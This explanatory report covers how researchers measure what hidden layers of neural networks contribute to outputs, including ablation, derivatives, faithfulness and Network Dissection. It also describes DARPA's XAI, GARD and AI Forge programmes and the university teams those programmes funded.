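# DARPA-funded academic research on what each layer of a neural network contributes to its outputs

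## What a hidden layer does and what it means to contribute to an answer

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an answer, such as the word "dog", through a long series of simple arithmetic steps called layers. People can understand the photograph and the answer, but the lists of numbers that pass between the middle layers have no obvious meaning, even though the answer depends on them. Since the 2010s, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, has paid university teams to find out what those layers do and how they affect particular answers. This field is called interpretability or explainable AI. Image classifiers are the easiest networks to start with because a reader can follow the arithmetic on an actual picture.

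### From pixels to class scores

A computer stores a colour picture 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high as a list of 3,072 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue in every pixel. In *Image Classification with CNNs*, a lecture from a Stanford course, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) follow such a picture through one layer. The layer contains a filter, a block of 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 numbers called weights. At each position on the picture, the layer multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, then adds the 75 products and a constant to get a single number. The filter fits in 28 positions across and 28 down, so sliding it over the whole picture produces a grid of 28 by 28 numbers. Finally, the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero, which is written as max(0, z).

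The numbers that remain are activations, and the grid is the filter's feature map. A high activation marks a place where the picture matches the pattern in the filter's weights. Six filters produce six maps, 4,704 numbers in all, and the next layer takes these maps as its input in place of the picture. In the Stanford example, that layer applies ten new filters, each to all six maps at once, and produces ten 24-by-24 maps.

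LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of deep learning for *Nature*, use "unit" to mean a single position on a feature map. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, a survey of interpretability research, count a whole filter channel as one unit. The second usage suits this subject better, because a filter that responds to stripes detects them anywhere in the image. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and their units are called hidden units.

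The network's final output is one score for each class it can recognize. For a photograph of a Samoyed, a white, wolf-like dog, LeCun and his co-authors report scores of 16 for Samoyed, 5.7 for papillon, 2.7 for Pomeranian and 0.4 for white wolf. The class with the highest score is the network's answer, so contributing to an answer means contributing to one of these scores. Transformers, the design behind current language models, chain their layers differently, but they also pass unlabelled numbers from step to step.

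Training sets the network's weights, which LeCun and colleagues compare to knobs. A typical system in 2015 had hundreds of millions of them. The network receives an image that a person has labelled, and a formula measures how far its scores are from the desired ones. The computer then uses calculus to find, for each weight, how much the error would change if that weight increased slightly. It works backwards from the scores, one layer at a time, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. It repeats this cycle over many small batches of images until the average error stops falling. Researchers then test the network on images it has never processed.

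This procedure does not specify what a hidden layer should contain. The label "Samoyed" sets a target only for the final scores, so a filter in a hidden layer ends up with whatever weights helped to reduce the error, and nobody names it. Its position in the layer is also arbitrary, because swapping two filters in the same layer, along with the weights applied to their maps, leaves every score unchanged.

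First-layer filters often respond to edges at a particular angle, and LeCun and his co-authors describe later layers as assembling edges into motifs, motifs into parts and parts into objects. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021), in *Deep Learning for AI*, go further and say they believe deep networks succeed because they combine features into more abstract ones in this way. According to the Stanford lecture, deeper filters are harder to visualise. The edge-to-object account is a fair summary of what tends to happen, but it does not identify what a given filter in a deep layer responds to.

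A network's size makes its answers even harder to explain. Gilpin and her co-authors write that ResNet, a widely used image classifier, has about 50 million weights and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations for a single image. A computer can print every operation as a complete account of one answer, but no person could learn anything from the printout. A useful explanation has to leave most of the operations out.

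### Three meanings of "contribute"

The claim that a hidden unit contributed to the score for "zebra" could mean that the unit's activation correlates with the score. To check this, a researcher runs many images through the network without changing it, records the unit's activation and the score for each image, and computes the correlation. The result describes the whole set of images, since a single image gives only one pair of numbers. The two can correlate even if there is no path from the unit to the score. For example, a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero can still correlate with the "zebra" score because it responds to the same animals.

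A unit's contribution could also mean how fast the score changes when the unit's activation rises by a tiny amount, with the image and the rest of the layer held fixed. This rate is the derivative of the score with respect to the unit, and the backward calculation used in training computes it for every unit at once. The derivative measures sensitivity, which is easy to confuse with responsibility for the score. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017) write that sensitivity explains a variation of the score but not the score itself. Their example is a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. The derivative is large at the flower pixels because changing them in the right way would uncover more of the bird and probably raise the "rooster" score. But flowers are not evidence of a rooster, and the network's score was based on the red comb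 and wattle.

Derivatives can also be unstable. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) fed an image network successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The derivative of the "barbell" score changed much faster from frame to frame than the score did.

The researcher may also mean that the score would have been different without the unit. Ablation tests this by replacing the unit's activation with another value, running the later layers again, and subtracting the new score from the old. The researcher has to choose the replacement value because a network has no empty setting for a unit. Zero is the usual choice, but it may be an unusual value for some units. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, make the choice explicit. They measure contributions as differences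 from a reference input, and they tell users to pick it by asking what they want to measure differences against. Black is a natural reference for handwritten digits on a black background. For a DNA sequence, they use either the average frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence.

In a network without ReLUs or other nonlinearities, setting a unit to zero lowers the score by the unit's derivative times its activation. For example, if the score is y = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂, the derivative for h₁ is w₁, and setting h₁ to zero lowers the score by w₁h₁. Any active unit with a non-zero weight therefore matters. This relationship can fail when the network has nonlinearities. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical taxonomy of attribution scores, gives a smooth example, 1 − e^(−5x), which climbs steeply and then levels off. At x = 1 the derivative is about 0.034,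 so the input looks nearly irrelevant, but setting x to 0 lowers the output from 0.993 to 0.

The same thing happens to hidden units. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) describes a network that doubles its input and then caps the result at 1. (The printed formula has "max" where a cap needs "min".) With an input of 1, the hidden unit has a value of 2. This is above the cap, so a small change to the unit doesn't affect the output and the derivative is zero, but removing the unit lowers the output from 1 to 0.

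### Two units that fire on stripes

Ablation looks like the winner so far. A slightly larger example shows that it can fail as well. Shrikumar and her co-authors drew the original for two inputs, and it works equally well with two hidden units, h₁ and h₂. Both fire on stripes, so on any image both are 1 or both are 0. The later layers combine them into a score:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − h₁ − h₂)

On a striped image, the part inside the brackets is max(0, −1), which is 0, so y is 1. On an image without stripes, it is max(0, 1), which is 1, so y is 0. The table gives each measurement, where removal means setting the activation to zero.

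| | Striped image | Image without stripes |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Score y | 1 | 0 |
| Derivative of y for either unit | 0 | 1 |
| y after removing one unit | 1 | 0 |
| y after removing both units | 0 | 0 |

Across images, each unit correlates perfectly with the score. On the striped image, the derivative for each unit is 0 because h₁ + h₂ is already well past the point where the score stops rising. The derivative is large only on the image without stripes, where both units are inactive. On the striped image, removing either unit alone leaves the score y at 1 because the other unit is enough to keep it there, but removing both lowers it to 0. A researcher who tested the units one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, even though together they account for the entire score.

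A third unit, h₃, might also fire on stripes but have outgoing weights of zero. On the striped image, every single-unit test would give the same result for h₃ as for h₁: perfect correlation, zero derivative, and no effect on removal. Yet h₁ is half of the mechanism, while h₃ contributes nothing to the score. Removing units in pairs distinguishes them, because the score collapses when h₁ and h₂ are removed together but survives when h₃ is removed with either of them. The number of groups to test grows quickly, however. Gilpin and colleagues count 2,048 channels in some ResNet layers, which makes about 2.1 million pairs and 1.4 billion groups of three, and a network may have more than three copies of what it needs.

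Removing h₁ and h₂ together also does not determine how to divide the credit between them. If they are removed one at a time, the whole drop occurs when the second one is removed, whether that is h₁ or h₂. Giving each half the credit is sensible, but it is a convention that does not follow from the network's arithmetic.

The example proves only that the measures can disagree, and experiments have to determine how often they do in a trained network. But because they can disagree, the statement "unit 212 contributed 0.3 to the answer" is close to meaningless on its own. Researchers have to specify whether they measured correlation, derivative or ablation, and for ablation, what replaced the unit and which other units were removed with it.

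### One answer or the whole network

What a researcher wants to explain is a separate question from how to measure a contribution. Gilpin and her co-authors distinguish explaining why a particular input led to a particular output from explaining what information a network contains. They compare the first to tracing one run of a computer program and the second to describing the program's data structures.

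In the 2020 review, Samek and colleagues give an example of explaining a single answer. A small network predicted that a certain concrete mix would be weak. The explanation listed the mix's low cement content and below-average age as reasons for the low prediction, partly offset by its high blast furnace slag content. This explanation applies only to that mix, and another mix might be predicted to be weak for different reasons. A description of the network would have to hold for every mix. Some models are simple enough to describe this way, and *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) gives the example of small decision trees, which a person can understand in full. For a deep network, researchers settle for partial descriptions, such as a prototype of the input that produces the highest value of a given score. The 2020 review notes that such a prototype is of little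 use in a borderline case, where one wants to know what counted for and against the answer.

The description "h₁ fires on stripes" is true and useful, but it doesn't show whether h₁ affected the answer for a given photograph. The same caution applies to whole layers. Gilpin and her co-authors cite an experiment in which a hidden layer from a network trained to recognise objects was also used, with a simple classifier on top, to sort pictures of scenes. The experiment shows that the layer held information about scenes, but not whether the original network used that information to name objects.

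### Faithfulness

Any explanation short enough to read simplifies the network, and the simplification may be false. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation.

An explanation can be faithful to how a system works and still seem implausible to an expert. In their 2017 paper, Samek and colleagues retell the case of a system that learned from hospital records to predict the risk of dying from pneumonia. It rated asthma patients with heart problems as being at lower risk than healthy people, because most such patients in the records had been under close medical supervision and so had died less often. An explanation that named asthma as a reason for a low predicted risk would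 seem absurd to any doctor, but the doctor would need to hear it because it accurately describes how the system made its prediction.

For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. People who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Nor does better performance by users show that explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust, even though none of the highlights showed how the system reached its answer.

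Explanations must still be tested against the network. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) collects several ways to do this. If the explanation can make predictions, researchers measure how closely they match the network's. If it ranks features by importance, researchers alter the top-ranked features and see whether the output changes, or check that the features ranked as unimportant really are.

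Such tests carry assumptions of their own. Jacovi and Goldberg found three behind the tests of their day, and they set them out without vouching for them. One holds that two models give the same answers only if they reason in the same way. The stripe units are a counterexample: a network that computes y = h₁ and ignores h₂ gives the same answer as the original on every image, yet removing h₁ ruins one and leaves the other unharmed. Another assumption is that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. If h₁ and h₂ are the input to the rest of the network, that is false too, and a test that erases only the top-ranked unit would reject a correct explanation. (The remaining assumption, that similar answers to similar inputs reflect similar reasoning, survives this particular example.)

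Jacovi and Goldberg expect counterexamples to be found for every method, because an explanation that leaves things out must be wrong for some inputs. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of inputs, and whether that is faithful enough for the intended use. In 2020 they had no formula for the degree of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still says that researchers assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, because a model's decision process is not directly observable. Researchers can inspect every activation in a network, but they have no agreed short account of the computation against which to check an explanation.

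## The DARPA programmes and the universities they paid

DARPA runs no laboratories of its own. It publishes a call for proposals, picks teams from universities and companies, and pays them for a few years to work on the problem it has set. Its calls, its accounts of its programmes and the acknowledgements in research papers reveal much about whom it paid to study hidden layers, though the acknowledgements are the easiest of these to read too much into.

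### What an acknowledgement proves

DARPA funded work on deep vision networks through programmes with other aims. Mind's Eye paid for systems that recognise and describe actions in video. Mathematics of Sensing, Exploitation and Execution (MSEE) paid for mathematical methods of interpreting data from many kinds of sensor. Ross Girshick, Jeff Donahue, Trevor Darrell and Jitendra Malik at Berkeley acknowledged both programmes in a 2014 paper that introduced R-CNN, which uses a deep network to find objects in photographs. In the same paper, they examined what some of the network's hidden units respond to. They also acknowledged Toyota, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and a Defense Department scheme for university research, and thanked Nvidia for donated processors.

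A note like this shows that DARPA money supported some of the work. It doesn't show how much DARPA contributed, whether the money paid for the experiments on hidden units or for a student's salary, or whether DARPA asked for the result. A professor on a DARPA team also writes papers that other sponsors pay for, so a place on the team doesn't make everything from that laboratory DARPA-funded.

### The 2016 call

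The Explainable AI (XAI) programme made explanation itself the goal. DARPA published the call on 10 August 2016 and gave proposers until 1 November. It wanted systems that could explain themselves to the people who depend on them. It had in mind an intelligence analyst whose software flags suspicious activity and raises many false alarms, and an operator testing an autonomous vehicle who has to decide which missions to trust it with.

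In its 2016 call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, DARPA blamed the problem partly on AI's success. Early AI programs reasoned with symbols that people could more or less read, and they could print their inference steps as the basis for an explanation. But they were expensive to build and broke down in messy real situations. The machine-learning systems that replaced them worked better but were harder to understand.

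DARPA then assumed this was a general trade-off. It wrote of an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. Deep networks often predict best and explain least, while decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple tests, are easy to follow but less accurate. David Gunning, who managed the programme, and David Aha, who led its evaluation team, wrote more cautiously in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) that there "seems to be" such a tension. Their graph of the trade-off, which has deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other, contains no measurements, and they called it "notional". DARPA itself described measuring the effectiveness of an explanation as an unsolved research problem, so real measurements would have been hard to get.

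DARPA therefore assumed the trade-off between accuracy and clarity, and none of these documents tests it. Because DARPA expected no technique to be best at both, it funded a range of techniques so that future developers could choose how much accuracy to give up for clarity.

### Three strategies

DARPA suggested three ways to make a system explainable and let proposers combine them or offer something else.

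In deep explanation, a team modifies a deep network or adds to it so that people can understand more of what it does. The team might change the training data, the arrangement of layers or the formula for the error, in the hope that hidden units come to represent things people can name. DARPA pointed to earlier work that turned hidden-layer activations back into pictures, and to techniques for linking units with concepts. It also suggested training a second network to write explanations, much as other networks caption photographs. The second network would not need to identify what the first network's units represent.

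Interpretable models are an alternative to opaque networks. DARPA's examples included short lists of if-then rules, models of cause and effect, and grammars that describe a scene as an arrangement of parts. A person can read such a model directly, so there may be no hidden layer to explain. DARPA was willing to fund these models even if they performed less well.

Model induction treats the trained system as a black box. Researchers feed it inputs, record its outputs and fit a simpler model that behaves in nearly the same way. DARPA cited a method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) that explains the predictions of any classifier in this way. Model induction is attractive because it needs only inputs and outputs, so it works on almost any system.

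Some of these suggestions could lead to explanations that are convincing but false. A network trained to write explanations could mention a zebra's stripes whether or not the stripes affected the first network's answer. For model induction, DARPA proposed using story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. In the terms Jacovi and Goldberg used four years later, this method aims for plausibility, and a team using it would need separate evidence of faithfulness.

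In its call for proposals, DARPA ruled out grants and offered contracts, cooperative agreements and a more flexible arrangement called an "other transaction". The size of the awards would depend on the quality of the proposals and the money available. Funded teams had to submit monthly reports, documented software with its source code, and a final technical report. DARPA did not expect to restrict publication of fundamental research, which helps explain why so much of the programme's work appeared in conference papers.

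### The teams

Work began in May 2017. In Phase 1, which lasted 18 months, each team demonstrated its system on problems of its own choosing. Phase 2 was planned as 30 months of government evaluations. Eleven teams built explainable systems. Another team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory served as the independent evaluator.

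Universities led seven of the eleven development teams. Two companies, Charles River Analytics and Raytheon BBN, and two research centres, SRI International and PARC, led the other four, each with university partners. Five teams worked only on data analysis, such as answering questions about images or recognising activities in video. Three worked only on autonomy, which meant explaining the choices of a learned agent in a game or a simulator. Berkeley, UCLA and Charles River worked on both.

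Some of the funded teams were not trying to read hidden layers. Carnegie Mellon looked for the training examples that most influenced an agent's behaviour. Rutgers selected a few examples that would best teach a person how a model draws its conclusions. The University of Texas at Dallas built models from probability and logic. PARC placed a model of human cognition on top of a simulated drone's controller.

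The table lists the other seven teams, which planned either to examine a network's hidden layers or to replace them with something more readable. The descriptions record what the teams set out to do, because they follow Gunning and Aha, who wrote early in the programme.

| Lead | Partners | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | Boston University, University of Amsterdam, Kitware | Build networks with an explicit, readable structure, and train additional networks to explain existing ones |
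| Charles River Analytics | University of Massachusetts, Brown University | Find how a network represents concepts that users have defined, include or remove those concepts, and build a causal model from the effects |
| UCLA | Oregon State University, Michigan State University | Combine interpretable networks with graphs that break a scene into parts and causes |
| Oregon State University | None listed | Attach an explanation network to each decision network, and have experts label the few features it produces |
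| SRI International | University of Toronto, University of Guelph, University of California, San Diego | Use attention, which weights some parts of the input more heavily than others, to locate the evidence for an answer |
| Raytheon BBN | Georgia Institute of Technology, MIT, University of Texas at Austin | Match individual units to concepts such as wheels, and highlight the image regions linked to the most influential units |
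| Texas A&M University | Washington State University | Train a simple model to imitate a deep one, and extract knowledge from the deep one |

These teams do not all fit neatly into DARPA's strategies. The Charles River team planned to search the network's internal representation for particular concepts and then intervene on them. This is closer to ablation than to the black-box testing that Gunning and Aha's label for the approach, "causal model induction", suggests.

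Oregon State reports an award of $7.1 million, which is about $1.8 million a year over four years. Gunning and Aha give no award sizes. DARPA let these vary with the proposals, so multiplying Oregon State's figure by eleven would not give a reliable budget for the programme.

Some universities also received money through teams that others led. MIT belonged to a team led by a defence contractor. Oregon State led one team and was a partner on UCLA's, while UCLA and Texas A&M each led a team and were partners on the one at Dallas. An acknowledgement that thanks only "the DARPA XAI programme" may therefore not show which team's money paid for the work. An award number usually identifies the team.

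A citation in DARPA's account is weaker evidence of funding than an acknowledgement in the paper itself. To describe Raytheon BBN's plan for matching units to concepts, Gunning and Aha cite a paper that Bolei Zhou and four colleagues presented in May 2015. The XAI programme started two years later, so it built on that paper but cannot have paid for it.

### How DARPA planned to judge an explanation

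DARPA wanted explanations that helped people, and it designed the evaluation to test whether they did. IHMC supplied a model in which an explanation changes the user's mental model, or idea of how the system works. A better mental model should then help the user perform the task and rely on the system only when that is warranted. The evaluators could test each stage, for example by asking users to predict what the system would do in a new situation.

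For the first round of experiments, the Naval Research Laboratory and IHMC drew up a framework with four conditions. Users would do a task with a system that gave no explanations, the same system with full explanations, a version with only partial ones, or a leading system that could not explain itself. Comparing the same system with and without explanations isolates their effect. The fourth condition can show whether making a system explainable has reduced its accuracy.

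The framework lacked a direct test of faithfulness. Gunning and Aha's table of measures includes the accuracy of an explanation only as a subjective user rating. The prediction test comes closer, because a false account of the system should often lead people to predict its behaviour wrongly. But it is still indirect, and open to the objection that Jacovi and Goldberg raised with their random highlights.

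The call had proposed fully automated checks that developers could run as often as they liked, along with online studies and more intensive experiments with users. By 2019, Gunning and Aha were writing that an automatic measure would be convenient, but that explanations had to be judged by whether they helped their users. Helping users is a reasonable standard for a tool, but not for a claim about what a hidden layer contributes to an answer.

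DARPA had also intended to run Phase 2 on common problems defined by the government evaluator, but in the 2019 account, the developers and the evaluator chose the problems together. If teams worked on different tasks, their scores would not show which way of explaining a network was best. An explanation of a driving decision might help its users more than an explanation of a photograph because the driving task was easier to explain.

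### GARD and AI Quantified

The XAI programme ended in 2021, but DARPA continued to fund research on how far people can rely on AI models. Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) paid for defences against attackers who alter an input to fool a model, for example by carefully placing a few stickers on a street sign. AI Quantified seeks mathematical guarantees about what a model can and cannot do, and aims to assess models without access to their internals.

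That aim suits a military buyer, because a company that sells a model may not hand over its weights, and a guarantee that depended on inspecting them would then be useless. Even so, AI Quantified has also paid for theoretical work on what each layer of a language model contributes to its answer. Like the R-CNN paper, a paper on hidden layers that acknowledges GARD or AI Quantified was partly funded by DARPA, but under a programme with a different main purpose.

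### What AI Forge asks for

DARPA made interpretability a headline goal again in 2026. Its *AI Forge* (2026), published on 1 June, announced a programme that the agency had developed jointly with the NSF, in collaboration with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that works on measuring and testing AI. The White House's AI Action Plan had called for such a programme in July 2025. DARPA argues that some problems matter greatly for national security but offer companies no immediate profit. It wants universities to work on these problems using computing power and models from the leading AI companies.

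DARPA's *AI Forge* lists five challenges on interpretability, five on keeping AI systems under control, and five on resisting attacks. The list came out of a workshop in January 2026, where DARPA brought together eight AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies. Two of the interpretability challenges relate most directly to hidden layers.

The first concerns the causes of a model's decisions. DARPA complains that many current methods find only correlations, such as "this feature mattered". It wants researchers to identify the internal mechanisms that cause a decision, and to work out how those mechanisms behave under stress and change while the system is running. An operator should then be able to predict what a model will do, as well as explain it afterwards.

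The idle stripe detector h₃ shows why correlation is not enough. But "correlational" only loosely describes existing methods. Many use derivatives, and DARPA's own XAI programme had already funded a team that planned to add and remove concepts inside a network. In the challenge document, DARPA acknowledges "promising academic research" on causes, so its main complaint is that this research has not yet moved from small demonstrations to tools that operators can use. DARPA cites no studies to show how far short the research falls.

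The other challenge is automation. According to DARPA, interpretability methods do not currently scale because they depend too much on experts who analyse one model at a time. It wants systems that automatically explain models of text, images, sound and other data, and adapt the explanations to different users' needs. It warns that an automated system could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that lead people to trust a model too much, so the explanations would need continuous checking against the model. This concern is a big change from 2016, when DARPA invited researchers to rationalise plausible explanations. DARPA has not said how the checking should work, which is the hardest part of the challenge because there is no agreed standard for faithfulness.

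The three remaining interpretability challenges go well beyond hidden layers, so a university could win an AI Forge interpretability award without examining any layers. One challenge is to find out why a system failed after a long series of interactions, without looking at its internals. Another is to find ways to trace a whole sequence of actions by AI agents, which make plans and use software tools. The last is to judge scientific results from AI systems that may know more than the people checking them.

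### AI Forge since June 2026

DARPA said in June that a nonprofit would run the programme's research forum, without naming one. GovSignals, which operates the forum's website, says in *About AI Forge* that Riverside Research issues the calls for proposals and negotiates subcontracts with the winning universities. Riverside Research (2026) describes itself as a national security nonprofit. A governing council chooses the projects. Matthew Marge, the programme's manager at DARPA, shows DARPA as the council's lead and the NSF as co-lead in his slides from 5 August, *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026).

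The process is much faster than for XAI. In each round, a university may submit one abstract of up to five pages on a single challenge. Selected teams then present at a pitch day, and the winners receive 12-month awards. Marge's slides mention "6-month venture cycles", which seems to mean the time between rounds, since GovSignals expects new calls about every six months. Only US universities and military academies can apply, and the lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident. Overseas universities therefore cannot lead a project, although several were partners in XAI.

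In its request for information, DARPA described projects costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first round was capped at $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads, with cloud computing estimated separately. That is close to the yearly average of $1.8 million for Oregon State's XAI award, but the XAI teams had four years. A 12-month award might pay for a good test of an existing method, but the schedule would be tight for developing a new one and testing whether it works on a large model.

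Access to the models could be an even bigger constraint. Marge's slides show AI companies contributing computing power and "frontier model credits". Such credits normally let researchers send inputs to a company's model and receive its outputs. Finding the internal causes of a decision also requires the model's activations, and it is unclear from the published terms whether companies will provide them. Teams could study models whose weights are public, but they would have to show that their findings apply to the models the programme is meant to help the government use.

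In late August, the forum's website listed 129 participating institutions, including all seven universities that had led XAI teams, but joining the forum brings no money. The site showed no active projects or published results, and GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* page marked the first round as closed. DARPA's programme page, *AI Forge*, reports nearly 130 responses to the request for information but, as of October 2026, does not name an administrator or any winners.

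DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months, so the next list would be due around December 2026. In August, Marge was still presenting the five interpretability challenges from June as the first-round challenges.

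## Matching units in each layer to things people can name

A researcher can study a hidden unit without changing the network by running many pictures through the trained network, recording which ones make the unit fire strongly, and working out what those pictures have in common. If a unit fires on lamps and on little else, "lamp" is a reasonable name for it. As with the stripe units, the name doesn't show whether the unit affected an answer.

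### Asking people what a unit responds to

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014), the MIT paper that Raytheon BBN's XAI team later built on, examined a network in this way. The network was trained on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of place, such as bedrooms and art galleries. None of the training labels named an object, but units for objects might have formed anyway, since people recognise a bedroom largely by its bed.

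A unit deep in the network responds to only part of a picture, so the team first had to find out which part. For each unit, they selected the images from a set of 200,000 that activated it most strongly. They covered a patch of 11 by 11 pixels, ran the image again and recorded how much the activation changed. Then they moved the patch by three pixels and repeated the test, about 5,000 times per image. The activation changed most when the patch hid something the unit depended on. In the last convolutional layer (a layer of sliding filters), a unit could in principle draw on a square 195 pixels wide, but the region that mattered was about 72 pixels wide.

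The team then showed online workers the 60 images that activated each unit most strongly, cropped to the relevant region. The workers named the common theme in their own words and marked any images that did not fit it. They also classified the theme, from simple colours and lines up to whole scenes. Each set of tasks contained three decoy images, and workers who failed to reject them could not submit an answer. In each layer, about 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their images.

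Many units in the last convolutional layer responded to objects. Of its 256 units, 15 responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, with each lamp unit responding most strongly to a different type of lamp. But 115 units did not detect any object. Zhou and colleagues suggest that those units may not have finished learning or may respond to textures and parts.

Objects that had their own units tended to be useful for recognizing scenes. The number of units for an object correlated at 0.54 with how common the object was in a set of scene photographs, and at 0.84 with how often it was the best clue to the type of scene. The team also deleted pieces of photographs, least important first, until the network was about to get the scene wrong. In bedrooms, the bed was among the remaining pieces 87% of the time. The network's answer therefore depends on beds, but the experiment altered the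 photographs rather than the units, so it cannot show that the answer depends on any particular bed unit.

### Network Dissection

Asking people about every unit takes too long for networks with thousands of units in a layer. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) instead used a large set of images that people had already labelled. The set, Broden, merges several existing collections and covers 1,197 concepts: colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For most concepts, the labels mark the exact pixels, but texture and scene labels apply to the whole image. One pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

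The method scores each unit against each concept in four steps.

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's feature map. This takes no training and no derivatives.
2. Find the activation that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. This is the unit's threshold. Because every unit has its own, a unit with generally high activations gains no advantage.
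3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the labelled image, filling in the new positions by interpolating between neighbouring values. In AlexNet, an early image classifier, the last convolutional layer's maps are only 13 by 13. Then mark every pixel at or above the threshold.
4. Count the pixels that the unit marks and the concept also covers, and divide by the number of pixels that fall in either. This fraction is called intersection over union, or IoU.

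Suppose a unit marks 40 pixels, the label "wheel" covers 50, and 30 pixels are in both. The union is 40 + 50 − 30 = 60 pixels, so the IoU is 30/60 = 0.5. The 10 marked pixels that are not on a wheel and the 20 wheel pixels left unmarked both lower the score. The real calculation adds up the intersections and the unions across all images that have labels of the relevant kind, then divides the first total by the second.

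Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector if its best IoU is above 0.04, and they name it after the concept with the best score. This threshold is low. If a unit marks 100 pixels and only 10 of them fall on a concept that covers 160 pixels, the two together cover 250 pixels, so the IoU is 10/250, or exactly 0.04.

The minimum score has to be fairly low because of the threshold in step 2. Each unit marks only about one position in 200, so if a concept covers 5% of the pixels, even a unit that marked only pixels inside it could score at most about 0.1. Bau and colleagues report that changing the minimum score changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. Still, a unit that scores 0.05 for "bus" gets the same name as one that scores 0.25, so a list of names doesn't show how closely each unit matches its concept.

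The researchers summarise a layer by counting its unique detectors, meaning the different concepts that at least one unit detects. Ten units that detect dogs add only one to the total.

### What the layers contain

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) compared the automatic labels with human-written descriptions in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the work. They used AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers. The table counts, by type, the units whose human-written description other people accepted. The last two rows give the share of labels that raters accepted for those units.

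| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Units with an accepted description | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colours | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Textures | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Materials | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Parts | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Objects | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scenes | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Human-written labels accepted | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
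| Automatic labels accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

The counts support the usual account that early layers respond to simple features and later ones to objects. Colour units fall from 36 of the 57 describable units in layer 1 to 12 of 194 in layer 5, while object units rise from 2 to 114. But the layers overlap a great deal, and layer 3 has 109 object units and 44 colour units. Even in layer 5, people accepted no description for about a quarter of the units.

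The automatic labels do worst in layer 1, where many filters respond to edges and Broden has little to describe them beyond colours and textures. The method can only assign names that are in Broden. It labelled one unit "crosswalk" that a person had described as "horizontal lines", and another "chequered" that a person had called "windows". A low score may therefore mean that the unit is hard to interpret, or only that Broden lacks the right word.

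A network's training task also affects which units it develops. A network trained to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input pictures were never coloured. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on objects, and deeper networks had more than shallow ones.

These experiments give mixed support to DARPA's assumption that there is a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Bau and colleagues found that networks with more unique object detectors also tended to be better at a separate task, recognising human actions. But adding batch normalisation, which rescales activations, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% and left it with far fewer detectors.

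### Rotating a layer

Naming individual units makes sense only if they are easier to interpret than random mixtures of units. Earlier researchers had reported that such mixtures were just as easy to interpret. If so, knowing that unit 212 detects lamps would reveal little about how the network organises information, because almost any mixture would detect something.

With two units, the alternative is easy to picture. Suppose h₁ fires on stripes and h₂ on wheels. Rotating the layer by 45 degrees replaces them with two mixtures:

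r₁ = 0.71h₁ + 0.71h₂

r₂ = 0.71h₂ − 0.71h₁

The new layer holds the same information, since the next layer can recover h₁ by computing 0.71r₁ − 0.71r₂. But r₁ fires on both stripes and wheels, so neither word describes it well.

Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to all 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, mixing every unit with every other. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. The later layers can undo the rotation, so the network's answers need not change. In the extended version of the paper, the team retrained the later layers from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotated layer and 51.9% with the original, so the later layers learned almost as well from units that matched far fewer nameable concepts.

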